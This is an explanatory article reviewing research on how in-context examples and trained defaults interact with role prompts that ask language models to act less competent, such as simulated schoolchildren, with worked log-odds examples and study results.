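# When in-context examples override role-specified limits on a language model's competence

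## Capability, displayed competence and the sources that set it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the same model can write like a professor or like a beginner. Developers sometimes want it to write like a beginner, for example when it simulates pupils for trainee teachers, or when it tutors language learners who may need simple words. They usually instruct the model to act below its ability. Whether it does so depends partly on that instruction and partly on the rest of the prompt and the tendencies the model learned in training.

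A prompt might begin, "You are a ten-year-old who is weak at fractions. Answer as that child would." It then gives five fraction problems with correct answers, starting with 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, and a sixth problem, 2/3 + 1/4, with no answer. A child who adds the tops and then the bottoms would write 3/7, but the correct answer is 11/12. The opening instructions favour 3/7 or another childish mistake, while the five worked examples favour 11/12.

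A chat model receives such a prompt as a list of labelled messages. The system message carries the developer's standing instructions, user messages carry what the person types, and assistant messages carry the model's earlier replies. OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a reference page for programmers, ranks system instructions above user instructions and treats assistant messages as coming from the model. But a developer can also write assistant messages by hand. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) used conversations with up to 50 scripted assistant turns that the model under test had never produced. The five solved fractions could be given as a plain list in the system message, or as five turns in which the "child" has apparently just got everything right, which would give the model a record that contradicts the role.

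The opening line of the fraction prompt is a role-specified limit, an instruction that assigns the model a character or job with less knowledge or skill than the model has. Each solved problem is an exemplar, meaning an example in the prompt of a question with its answer, or an earlier turn that serves as one. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that such examples cause without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe it as the ability to "carry on in the same vein", meaning that after a few input-output pairs that share a pattern, the model tends to complete the next pair the same way.

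### Ability and its display

Capability is what a model can do with the most favourable prompt and tools. Displayed competence is how well it performs in a particular context, measured as accuracy or task success. A model that gives the answer 11/12 when asked plainly and 3/7 when playing the role has the same capability both times.

The distinction is related to an older one in the cognitive sciences, Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. Displayed competence, despite its name, is a form of performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to tests of people and machines. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording confused her. A model with no chat training may fail the same test because it cannot produce the required format, even if it assigns the right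 completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A model playing a child who is weak at maths is not trying to add fractions correctly in that sense, so its mistakes are poor evidence of what it can do. A single success is also weak evidence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance across many questions is well above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly.

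### Three forces on one answer

The model still answers 11/12 when both the role and the exemplars are removed from the fraction prompt. This answer comes from a third source, the trained default, which is the helpful, correct way of answering that post-training makes the model's usual behaviour. Post-training follows the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that developers use post-training to reinforce helpful and accurate replies by a character called the Assistant and to discourage inaccurate ones.

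A model's tendency to answer correctly can override an instruction even when the prompt contains no exemplars. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes the same questions under a normal instruction and under a contrary one, such as "choose an incorrect option". For the questions a model answered correctly under the normal instruction, they measured how often it gave the correct answer again under the contrary one. On a reading test, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so 96% of the time, and the largest, with 27 billion, did so 4% of the time. Choosing any wrong option is easier than erring as a child would, though, and role prompts often fail even with large models. In Balog and Bakken's *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), six models told to answer as a fifth-grader scored between 0.96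 and 0.99 on reading questions where real pupils averaged 0.69.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three models internally represent their default character, the Assistant. They had each model play 275 characters, recorded its internal activity, and looked for the directions in that activity along which the characters differed most. The main direction ran from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, with the Assistant almost at the consultants' end. Pushing a model away from the Assistant along this direction made it readier to take on other characters. The researchers concluded that post-training ties models to the Assistant only loosely. They measured character rather than accuracy, so the study doesn't show how many fractions a model gets wrong once it has moved away from the Assistant.

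A little probability shows how the three forces combine. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, writes the chance of a correct answer as a product with one factor for the system prompt, one for each exemplar and one for the model's prior expectation. Dividing that product by the matching one for an incorrect answer, and taking logarithms, turns it into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(Y\mid p,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k)}{P(\bar Y\mid p,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k)}=\log\frac{P(p\mid Y)}{P(p\mid \bar Y)}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P(\pi_i\mid Y)}{P(\pi_i\mid \bar Y)}+\log\frac{P(Y)}{P(\bar Y)}$$

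*Y* is a correct answer to the new question, *Ȳ* an incorrect one, *p* the system prompt and π₁ to πₖ the exemplars. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. In the fraction prompt, the first term on the right is negative because the role of a weak child makes a correct answer less likely. The exemplar terms are positive, as is the last term, which reflects the trained default.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default contributes +2.2 to the log-odds of a correct answer, the role −1.8 and the five exemplars together +1.3. The default alone gives a correct answer 90% of the time. Adding the role lowers this to 60%, and adding the exemplars as well raises it to about 85%. In a model with no default, the role and exemplars would sum to −0.5, giving a correct answer only 38% of the time. The exemplars help in this example, but they could not outweigh the role without the default.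 Real models may not add evidence this way. De Wynter's experiments used artificial alphabets to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, so they don't measure how strong the default is.

An expert answer under a novice role therefore does not show whether the exemplars or the trained default produced it. Expert exemplars and the default both favour 11/12, so a model that ignored the exemplars could give the same answer as one that copied their level. To separate the two, an experimenter has to use exemplars that conflict with the default, such as ones that contain mistakes, or choose a task on which the default favours no particular answer. Camassa and Shiller did the latter when they told models to answer every question with "USA" while the scripted turns all answered "EU".

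They also ran pairs of conditions that swapped the instructed sentence with the one in the scripted turns, and the results clearly show the default. In one condition, the instruction was to repeat a true sentence, "The earth is round", while the scripted turns repeated the false one; the other condition reversed this. A second pair used "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful". Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction in 87% of trials when the instruction agreed with the model's training and in 6% when it did not. Most of the other 12 models showed a much smaller gap, and the average was 12 percentage points.

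Demonstrations that contradict a plain instruction often override it, but this does not settle the fraction case. Few experiments test a low-ability role directly against expert exemplars, and in many studies the model's trained default overrides the role before any exemplar appears.

### Lowering, revealing and adding competence

A role that works lowers the competence a model displays without changing its capability. Shanahan and colleagues call the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, and they reason that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of every character it can produce. The model playing the weak ten-year-old can therefore always add fractions. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe a "competence paradox" in which a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expert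 knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a novice.

A model shows competence leakage when it displays knowledge or skill that its assigned role should not have. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied this in 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what it had mastered and what it misunderstood. In a third-grade exercise on subtraction with regrouping, 67% of the departures from the profile were cases of a pupil using knowledge or procedures beyond its level. In another 12%, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned from the lesson when its understanding was supposed to stay the same. The researchers selected only conversations with at least one departure, so these percentages describe the kinds of departure and can't be used to estimate how often departures occur.

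In-context examples can reveal competence that the model already has. Five solved fraction problems teach a current model nothing new about fractions, so if its accuracy rises after them, the examples have restored competence that the role was suppressing. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability "latent" if prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and "absent" if it needs further training.

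Examples can also add competence that the model lacked. If the fractions were replaced with an invented operation whose rule appears only in the five examples, a correct sixth answer would depend on information from the prompt, and the model would lose the ability once the examples were removed. Five examples would often be too few, since average accuracy on de Wynter's artificial tasks peaked at 50 to 100. A retrieved document that contains an unpublished fact adds competence in the same temporary way. These cases make the definition of capability somewhat harder to apply, because the most favourable prompt would contain the answer. An evaluator who reports a capability therefore has to state what information the prompt was allowed to contain.

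Wrong answers are also ambiguous. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer. Similarly, a model that makes a fraction error under the novice role may be playing the role or may be unable to solve the problem. The simplest way to tell which is to ask the same question again without the role.

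### The share of the limit undone

To compare experiments it helps to have one number for how far exemplars restore the accuracy that a role took away. The share of the limit undone is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with role and exemplars}-\text{accuracy with role alone}}{\text{default accuracy}-\text{accuracy with role alone}}$$

where default accuracy is the model's accuracy on the same questions with neither role nor exemplars. The measure is a device of this reference and not an established metric, and the numbers that illustrate it are invented. Take the fraction model again: 0.90 by default, 0.60 with the role alone and 0.85 with the role and the five exemplars. The role removed 0.30. The exemplars gave back 0.25. The share is 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83.

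At a share of 0 the role still has its full effect, and at 1 accuracy has returned to the default. A negative share means that accuracy fell further after the exemplars, as it might if they contained mistakes. A share above 1 means that accuracy rose above the default, which suggests that the exemplars revealed or added something unrelated to the role. A fourth run, with exemplars and no role, checks for this. If accuracy in that run stays at the default of 0.90, the rise from 0.60 to 0.85 reflects a weakening of the role's effect. If it reaches 0.97, some of that earlier rise would probably have happened under any role or none.

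The ratio is reliable only if the role clearly lowers accuracy. If a role lowers accuracy only from 0.98 to 0.97, the denominator is 0.01, so the result depends on just two answers in a test of 200 questions. Even the fraction example needs a fair amount of data. If each of its three accuracies is measured on a separate set of 100 questions, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.15, so a true value of 0.6 could easily produce an estimate of 0.83. Using the same questions in every condition usually reduces this error.

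Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate is closely related, but it works question by question. It is the share of questions the model can answer that it still answers correctly when instructed not to. That suits an instruction to answer every question wrongly. A weak ten-year-old gets some fractions questions right, so a correct answer in that role is not automatically a failure, and accuracy over the whole set is a more natural measure.

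Neither measure shows whether the role had put the model at the right level to begin with. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked a large Qwen model to answer several real tests as a student. On third-grade mathematics questions, the simulated pupils answered about 50% correctly, while the actual pupils answered 83% correctly. On a Brazilian secondary-school science exam, the simulated students did better than the real ones, scoring about 82% against 39%. On the mathematics questions, in-context examples that undid part of the limit would have brought the simulated pupils' score closer to that of the real pupils.

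## Role descriptions used alone

In-context examples can undo a role's limits only if the role lowers performance on its own, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In some experiments, models answered worse when they played a child or a layperson. In others, they stayed close to perfect. In one study, some models did worse and others stayed close to perfect on the same questions.

### Roles that lowered accuracy

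The earliest evidence was fairly encouraging. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation tested whether the child understood that other people can hold false beliefs. In one version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. The parent then asks where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often answer "the drawer", while most children aged four and over know that he will look in the cupboard.

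Older simulated children generally did better. On the chocolate test, GPT-3.5-turbo improved steadily with simulated age, but GPT-4 gave a high proportion of correct answers even as a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old gave the right answer in baby talk, "Cup-cup! Choco!", so the role had changed how the child spoke without limiting its understanding.

Milička and colleagues used a role description in only two of their three prompt types. The third opened with about 100 lines from a recording of a real child and never stated the age, so it was closer to a set of examples. They judged it the best way to evoke a particular age, although GPT-4 was over-accurate with that prompt too. They also excluded silence and irrelevant replies from the accuracy figures, so answering "I don't know!" did not count as a failure.

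Results on adult exam questions are less consistent. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six OpenAI and Google models on 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. They asked each model every question 25 times per prompt. Each low-knowledge role was described in a single sentence. The "Toddler" was a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese, the "Young Child" sometimes mixed things up, and the "Layperson" had no special training in the subject.

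On GPQA Diamond, all three roles made o4-mini less accurate, and Toddler also made GPT-4o less accurate. On MMLU-Pro, Toddler and Layperson lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. Young Child, however, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4), which the researchers attributed to a quirk of that model.

Basil and colleagues conclude that low-knowledge roles consistently reduced performance across several models. That seems too strong for GPQA Diamond, where they identify a fall in four of the 18 combinations of three roles and six models. They also tested whether accuracy fell at all, not whether it fell to a toddler's level, which would be about 10% on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions. And their standard system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the toddler role appeared alongside a description that contradicted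 it.

A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model acted on the role's ignorance. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some of the roles contained only an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, and in the worst cases these cut accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. An experimenter who finds that a toddler role lowers accuracy by ten points therefore also needs to measure how much an irrelevant detail lowers it.

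The same researchers also tried six levels of education, from uneducated to graduate, and checked whether accuracy rose in that order. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels make 15 pairs, so a model with 12 in the expected order and 3 reversed would score 0.6. The effects of education were often inconsistent or negligible.

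### Roles that changed little

In August 2026, Balog and Bakken reported the clearest failure. They had data on how 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered questions about short texts. For each of 1,198 pupils, they created a simulated counterpart and gave it the same questions. The prompt told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the student "may not always answer correctly".

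| Who answered | Mean accuracy | Divergence from the pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 0.687 | – |
| A second group of real pupils | 0.661 | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.956 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 |

The last column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Let *P* be the share of real pupils in each band of scores, *Q* the share of simulated pupils, and *M* the average of the two. The divergence is

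$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

where *i* runs over the bands. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no scores in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of pupils score low, 60% in the middle and 20% high. If every simulated pupil scores high, the divergence is 0.61. If 80% of a group of guessers score low and 20% in the middle, it is only 0.31, because the guessers overlap with the pupils more.

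Guessing had a lower divergence than all six models in the pilot because its scores were more spread out, even though its mean was further from the pupils' mean than any model's was. The pupils answered about 30 questions each on average. Over 30 questions, someone with a 38% chance of getting each one right will typically score within about 9 points of 38%. At 97% the typical deviation is about 3 points, so the models' scores bunched together near the top, where few pupils were. The lower divergence shows how narrow the models' scores were, but it doesn't mean guessing is a good imitation of a child who reads.

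Balog and Bakken did not run the models without the role, so the pilot can't show exactly how much the role reduced accuracy. But because accuracy cannot exceed 1, the reduction was at most 4.4 percentage points for Mixtral and 1.5 for Gemini-3.7-Flash, so exemplars would have had almost no lost accuracy to restore. The language of the instructions does not explain the small effect, since the two models that also received the prompt in Norwegian scored 0.963 and 0.969.

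Results in algebra are much the same. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models descriptions of five students, ranging from a near-expert to a struggling student with low mastery of most algebra concepts. The models answered 379 multiple-choice questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and scored between 96.8% and 100% whichever student they were playing.

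An and colleagues connect this to a 2024 experiment in which Benedetto and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a numeric skill level from 1 to 5 and asked it to pick the answer that such a student would give. The model scored 0.92 with no skill level and 0.90 at the highest one. An and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting compresses scores towards the top, but these two figures can't establish that, because a very good student should score about as well as the unconstrained model. The level 1 score is the one that matters. Their other criticism, that trivial changes to the prompt's wording altered the results, is more damaging. In *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning*, Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues themselves describe earlier role-play without examples as poorly aligned with real students' answers.

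### Eleven models on the same questions

The best evidence on whether roles work comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025), because it tested models both with and without a role. Eleven models answered 489 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, first normally and then as an average student in the relevant grade.

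To place models and pupils on one scale, the researchers used the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* the question's difficulty, which they estimated from the share of real pupils who got it right. The average pupil has an ability of 0. Treating pupils' abilities as normally distributed, they converted each model's θ to a percentile, so that a model at 50 matches the average pupil.

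| Model | Grade 4 reading, no role | Grade 4 reading, with role | Grade 8 maths, no role | Grade 8 maths, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.9 | 24.5 | 99.7 | 93.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2 | 5.2 | 99.3 | 22.5 |

With only a role description, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores fell by 25 to 59 points across the six combinations of subject and grade, which suggests it can adapt to an instructed level. Its score was fairly close to the average pupil's in fourth-grade reading but far below it in eighth-grade maths. Qwen2.5-7B overshot even more, scoring at the 5th percentile in fourth-grade reading, where random guessing would score at about the 4th. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model tuned for teaching, dropped 75 points on one test in the table and 6 on the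 other. A few scores rose, including LLaMA2-13B's in twelfth-grade maths, which went from the 49th percentile to the 67th.

Near the top of the scale, a small change in percentile can reflect a large change in ability. In fourth-grade maths, LLaMA3.1-70B fell from the 99.6th percentile to the 97.6th, which is as large a drop on the underlying ability scale as one from the 50th percentile to the 25th. The role had some effect on that test, but the model started so far above the pupils that it remained well ahead of them.

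### The competence paradox

A model that has information about what children find difficult can still fail to act like a child. In a theoretical paper that reports no experiments, Yuan and colleagues explain this failure with their "competence paradox". They trace it to "prior-knowledge entanglement", the model's inability to set aside the methods it has learned. A simulated novice's mistakes therefore tend to look like expert work with a slip added rather than the product of a stable misunderstanding.

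They set three requirements for a faithful simulated student, illustrated here by the child who adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms. The child has to make this mistake wherever it applies, giving 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 and 3/7 for 2/3 + 1/4. The child's explanations have to match the mistake, and the mistake has to persist when the question is reworded or the conversation gets longer. Finally, the child still has to add whole numbers correctly, because the weakness is limited to fractions.

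A one-line role leaves the learner's knowledge and errors almost entirely unspecified. Yuan and colleagues propose labeling systems from E0 to E4 by how fully they specify these, and "act as a fifth-grader" would fall at E0, "unspecified". An and colleagues described their simulated algebra students in more detail, but the students' scores hardly changed either.

The paradox plausibly explains why the mistakes are the wrong kind, but it explains less convincingly why there are so few. A model can write 3/7 without forgetting fractions if it can predict that this child would write 3/7. Adults routinely pretend in this way. When Farajidizaji and Raina told their largest model to answer wrongly, in their July 2026 study, it usually did so even on questions it could answer correctly.

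In one transcript from Milička and colleagues, the model failed in a different way. They had asked it to explain child psychology as an expert before writing the child's part. The simulated two-year-old said that Maxi would look in the cupboard, and the model added a note that children of this age choose the cupboard because they don't understand what Maxi knows. The note describes the children's limitation correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the cupboard is the correct answer. The model's attempt to simulate a child's failure therefore produced the correct answer by accident.

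### Why the results disagree

Question difficulty could explain part of the disagreement. In the log-odds model of the fraction prompt, a role worth −1.8 lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%. On easier questions, where default accuracy is 99%, the same role lowers it only to 94%. A role could therefore have the same log-odds effect on PhD-level science and a fifth-grade reading test, but visibly lower accuracy only on the science. Difficulty can't explain the results of Srivatsa and colleagues, though. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-70B both started above the 98th percentile on the same fourth-grade reading questions, and only one model's percentile changed.

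The wording of the role description matters more. Most role prompts tell the model to be the student. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), a study of how to estimate the difficulty of maths questions, includes one that tells the model to "completely forget that you are an AI model". Another of its prompts casts the model as an expert who estimates what percentage of students will answer correctly. This role doesn't require the model to suppress what it knows. If a student would get the question wrong, predicting the wrong answer is accurate and helpful, so the instruction no longer conflicts with the model's trained default.

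Some evidence supports this idea. An and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lu and Wang listed the topics a student had mastered or was confused about and asked a model to predict the student's answer. Accuracy was 85.2% on mastered topics and 11.0% on topics that confused the student. This gap was much larger than the one role-play produced in algebra, but the subject and the detail of the profiles also differed. Srivatsa and colleagues compared three prompts on the same questions. The biggest changes came from the prompt that told the model to consider first whether an average student would answer correctly and, if not, to give that student's most likely wrong answer. However, this prompt didn't always bring the model closest to the average student.

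That last prompt shares a flaw with many role prompts. If 69% of pupils answer a question correctly, the typical pupil answers it correctly. A model that gave the typical answer to 100 such questions would score 100%, while the pupils averaged 69%. Some of the near-perfect scores in Balog and Bakken's pilot may therefore have occurred because the model took the request for a "typical" answer literally. This explanation doesn't apply to the struggling algebra student, whose typical answer should often have been wrong.

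Balog and Bakken also stated the target in the prompt, describing the student to two models as a below-average reader who gets only about two out of every three questions right. With Llama-3.3-70B, this barely changed the distance between the model's mean and the pupils' mean, which went from 0.279 to 0.277. With Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, the distance fell from 0.285 to 0.073 and the divergence from 0.713 to 0.106, far better than random guessing. The finding that guessing resembles pupils more than any model does therefore holds for the standard role prompt, but not for at least one model when the prompt gives a number.

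Whether a model follows even a direct instruction can depend on the wording. Farajidizaji and Raina used three wordings to instruct the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to report the opposite of the true sentiment in sentences from financial news. It failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the wordings, so it must have followed one wording almost every time and mostly failed to follow another.

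The effect of model generation is harder to judge. Stronger models often look worse at playing weak characters. GPT-4 was too accurate for its role where GPT-3.5-turbo was not, and Gemini-3.7-Flash scored higher than its smaller predecessor, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, when both played a fifth-grader. Milička and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is responsible. But o4-mini, a fairly recent model in the Wharton tests, lost accuracy under all three low-knowledge roles. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models were generally better at giving non-standard answers, with exceptions. On one set of arithmetic problems where the models were told to double the answer, the failure rate rose from 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion.

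These trends are compatible if larger models are better both at answering questions and at following explicit instructions. Such a model would give wrong answers when told to, but would fall back on the right answer when the prompt says only that it is a child and leaves it to infer which questions the child would miss. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B refused to aim for two out of three.

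Researchers also define success differently. Basil and colleagues looked for a lower score, Milička and colleagues for scores that rise with age, and Srivatsa and colleagues for a match with the average pupil. Balog and Bakken showed how easy it is to meet one standard and miss another. They randomly changed correct answers to incorrect ones in the models' near-perfect results until the mean score differed from the pupils' by only 0.001, but the errors were not concentrated on the questions real pupils found hard. The rank correlation between question difficulty for simulated and real pupils was 0.065 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.090 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, compared with 0.845 between two groups of real pupils.

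Telling Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite to get two out of three questions right produced a rank correlation of 0.320, which was better than random flipping but almost the same as the 0.319 from random guessing. Guessing probably did this well because true-or-false questions are easy to guess and pupils also find them easier than questions with several boxes to tick. A model can thus score about as badly as a ten-year-old and still be no better than guessing at identifying the questions a ten-year-old gets wrong. The researchers' own simulator, which limits how much of a text the model can remember, came closer to the pupils' distribution of scores.

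## Instructions against contrary demonstrations

*Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, describes work by Gu and colleagues in which models given a few demonstrations relied heavily on them and ignored even a detailed definition of the task. Ignoring the definition does little harm if the demonstrations fit it, so an experimenter needs demonstrations that contradict the instruction to see which one the model follows. The closest controlled test is the May 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller. It varies words, languages and writing styles rather than ability, so applying its results to novice roles requires further argument.

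### One trial

Each conversation opens with the system message "You are a helpful assistant." The first user message gives an instruction and a factual question. In the simplest condition, the instruction is to answer every question in the conversation with "USA", and the question might be who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The researchers script the assistant's reply as "EU". More questions follow, each with the same scripted reply, until the conversation contains N of these exchanges. The user then asks one more question, such as the atomic number of carbon, and the model writes its own answer. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

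N took twelve values: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 22, 31, 43 and 50. The researchers ran 35 sets of questions at each value, or 420 trials for every model and condition, and always used the model's most probable reply.

Five conditions had a fixed output. One set "USA" against "EU", and the other four used the paired sentences about being helpful and about the shape of the earth. Eight more conditions set a task, in four pairs that each ran in both directions. The instruction might ask for a Russian translation of each question while the scripted turns translated into French, or for JavaScript while the turns gave Python. The third pair set a casual persona with emoji against a formal academic one, and the fourth asked the model to work a liking or a dislike of being helpful into its answers.

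### How soon models gave way

| Model | Fixed output: followed instruction | Turns until 50% or less | Task-based: followed instruction | Turns until 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
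| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean | 27% | | 43% | |

The median model fell to 50% or below after two scripted turns in the fixed-output conditions and after six in the task-based ones. The percentages are averages over the twelve values of N, half of which are 8 or less, so evenly spaced values up to 50 would have produced lower figures.

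GPT-5.2's results on the tasks are odd. It probably followed some of the eight instructions throughout and dropped others almost at once, because a steady decline from full compliance to 50% at 43 turns would have given it an average well above its 57%. The two Llama models' results are even odder, and Camassa and Shiller don't explain them. Llama 3.3 still answered as instructed 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns.

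General ability did not significantly predict which models would keep following instructions despite contrary examples. The researchers compared the models' averages with their scores on GPQA, a PhD-level science test, and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Neither correlation was significant in the fixed-output conditions. In the task-based conditions, the correlation was 0.55 with IFBench (p = 0.052) and 0.35 with GPQA (p = 0.24). With only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

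The fall with N has two possible causes. More scripted turns provide more evidence for the pattern, but they also push the instruction further back in the conversation. No condition separated these effects by adding turns that neither followed nor broke the instruction. However, most of the fixed-output failures began after one or two very short exchanges, which distance can hardly explain.

It is also debatable whether the models were wrong, because the user in these conversations asks for "USA", gets "EU" up to 50 times and never objects. A reader might conclude that the user no longer minds. Hermes-4 reached this conclusion after 43 French translations, in a run where it reasoned before answering. It decided that the request for Russian had probably been a mistake and replied in French.

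Camassa and Shiller tested this by telling six models, in the "USA" condition, that the earlier replies were scripted and that the instruction would still apply once the scripting stopped. Five of the six then followed the instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 14% to 54%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 7% to 11%, so a misreading of the user's wishes explains some models' behaviour much better than others'. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 100% to 52%, which the researchers attributed to noise because they ran only 15 trials per cell in this comparison. But a drop that large would be unlikely by chance even in a single cell, and they had several cells.

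### What made an instruction last

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most extreme example of a model that followed instructions its training supported and abandoned the others. The average effect across the 13 models was smaller. The models followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and the instruction to say "I hate being helpful" in 18%. For the true and false sentences about the earth, the figures were 33% and 23%.

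The pattern was less consistent when models had to work the same preference into longer answers to questions about pets or coffee. The average gap shrank to 4 points, and five of the 13 models followed the contrary instruction more often than the one that agreed with their training. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction that agreed with its training 48 points more often than the contrary one, while Kimi K2 followed it 51 points less often. Opus's gap was 81 points on fixed sentences but only 1 point on these longer answers.

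This design also lacks a baseline. The shortest conversation had one scripted turn, so the results don't show how often Opus would have said "I hate being helpful" without any scripted turns. Some of its failures may be unrelated to the demonstrations.

The form of the answer had a more consistent effect, with 11 of the 13 models following task-based instructions more often than fixed-output ones. Task-based instructions require the model to deal with the question, and they also produce text that changes from turn to turn. The researchers tested these two differences separately on three models. In one condition, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities" while the scripted answers were always "economics", which requires reading the question but gives a one-word answer. In the others, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals while the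 scripted answers were about geography, or the reverse.

| Condition | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" against "EU" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Labelling the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Facts about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Facts about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Task-based average | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The results for Gemma and GPT-5.2 fit the researchers' conclusion that varied output protects an instruction against contrary demonstrations and that engaging with the question adds little. Llama 3.3's results contradict it. The paper describes Llama as too close to the ceiling to show a difference, but 51% is far from the ceiling, and both Llama models did worse on varied text than on single phrases.

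Letting a model reason before it answers helped a great deal. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on the tasks and from 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures) to 64% on fixed outputs. Hermes-4 rose from 4% to 60% on the tasks and from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs. Reasoning can still go wrong at the last step, as in one trial where Hermes-4 noted the conflict, concluded that the answer should be "USA" and wrote "EU".

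Resistance also depends on post-training. OLMo 3.1 is available at three stages of post-training. After training on sample replies alone, it followed task-based instructions 4% of the time. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised that to 22%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems did not raise it further.

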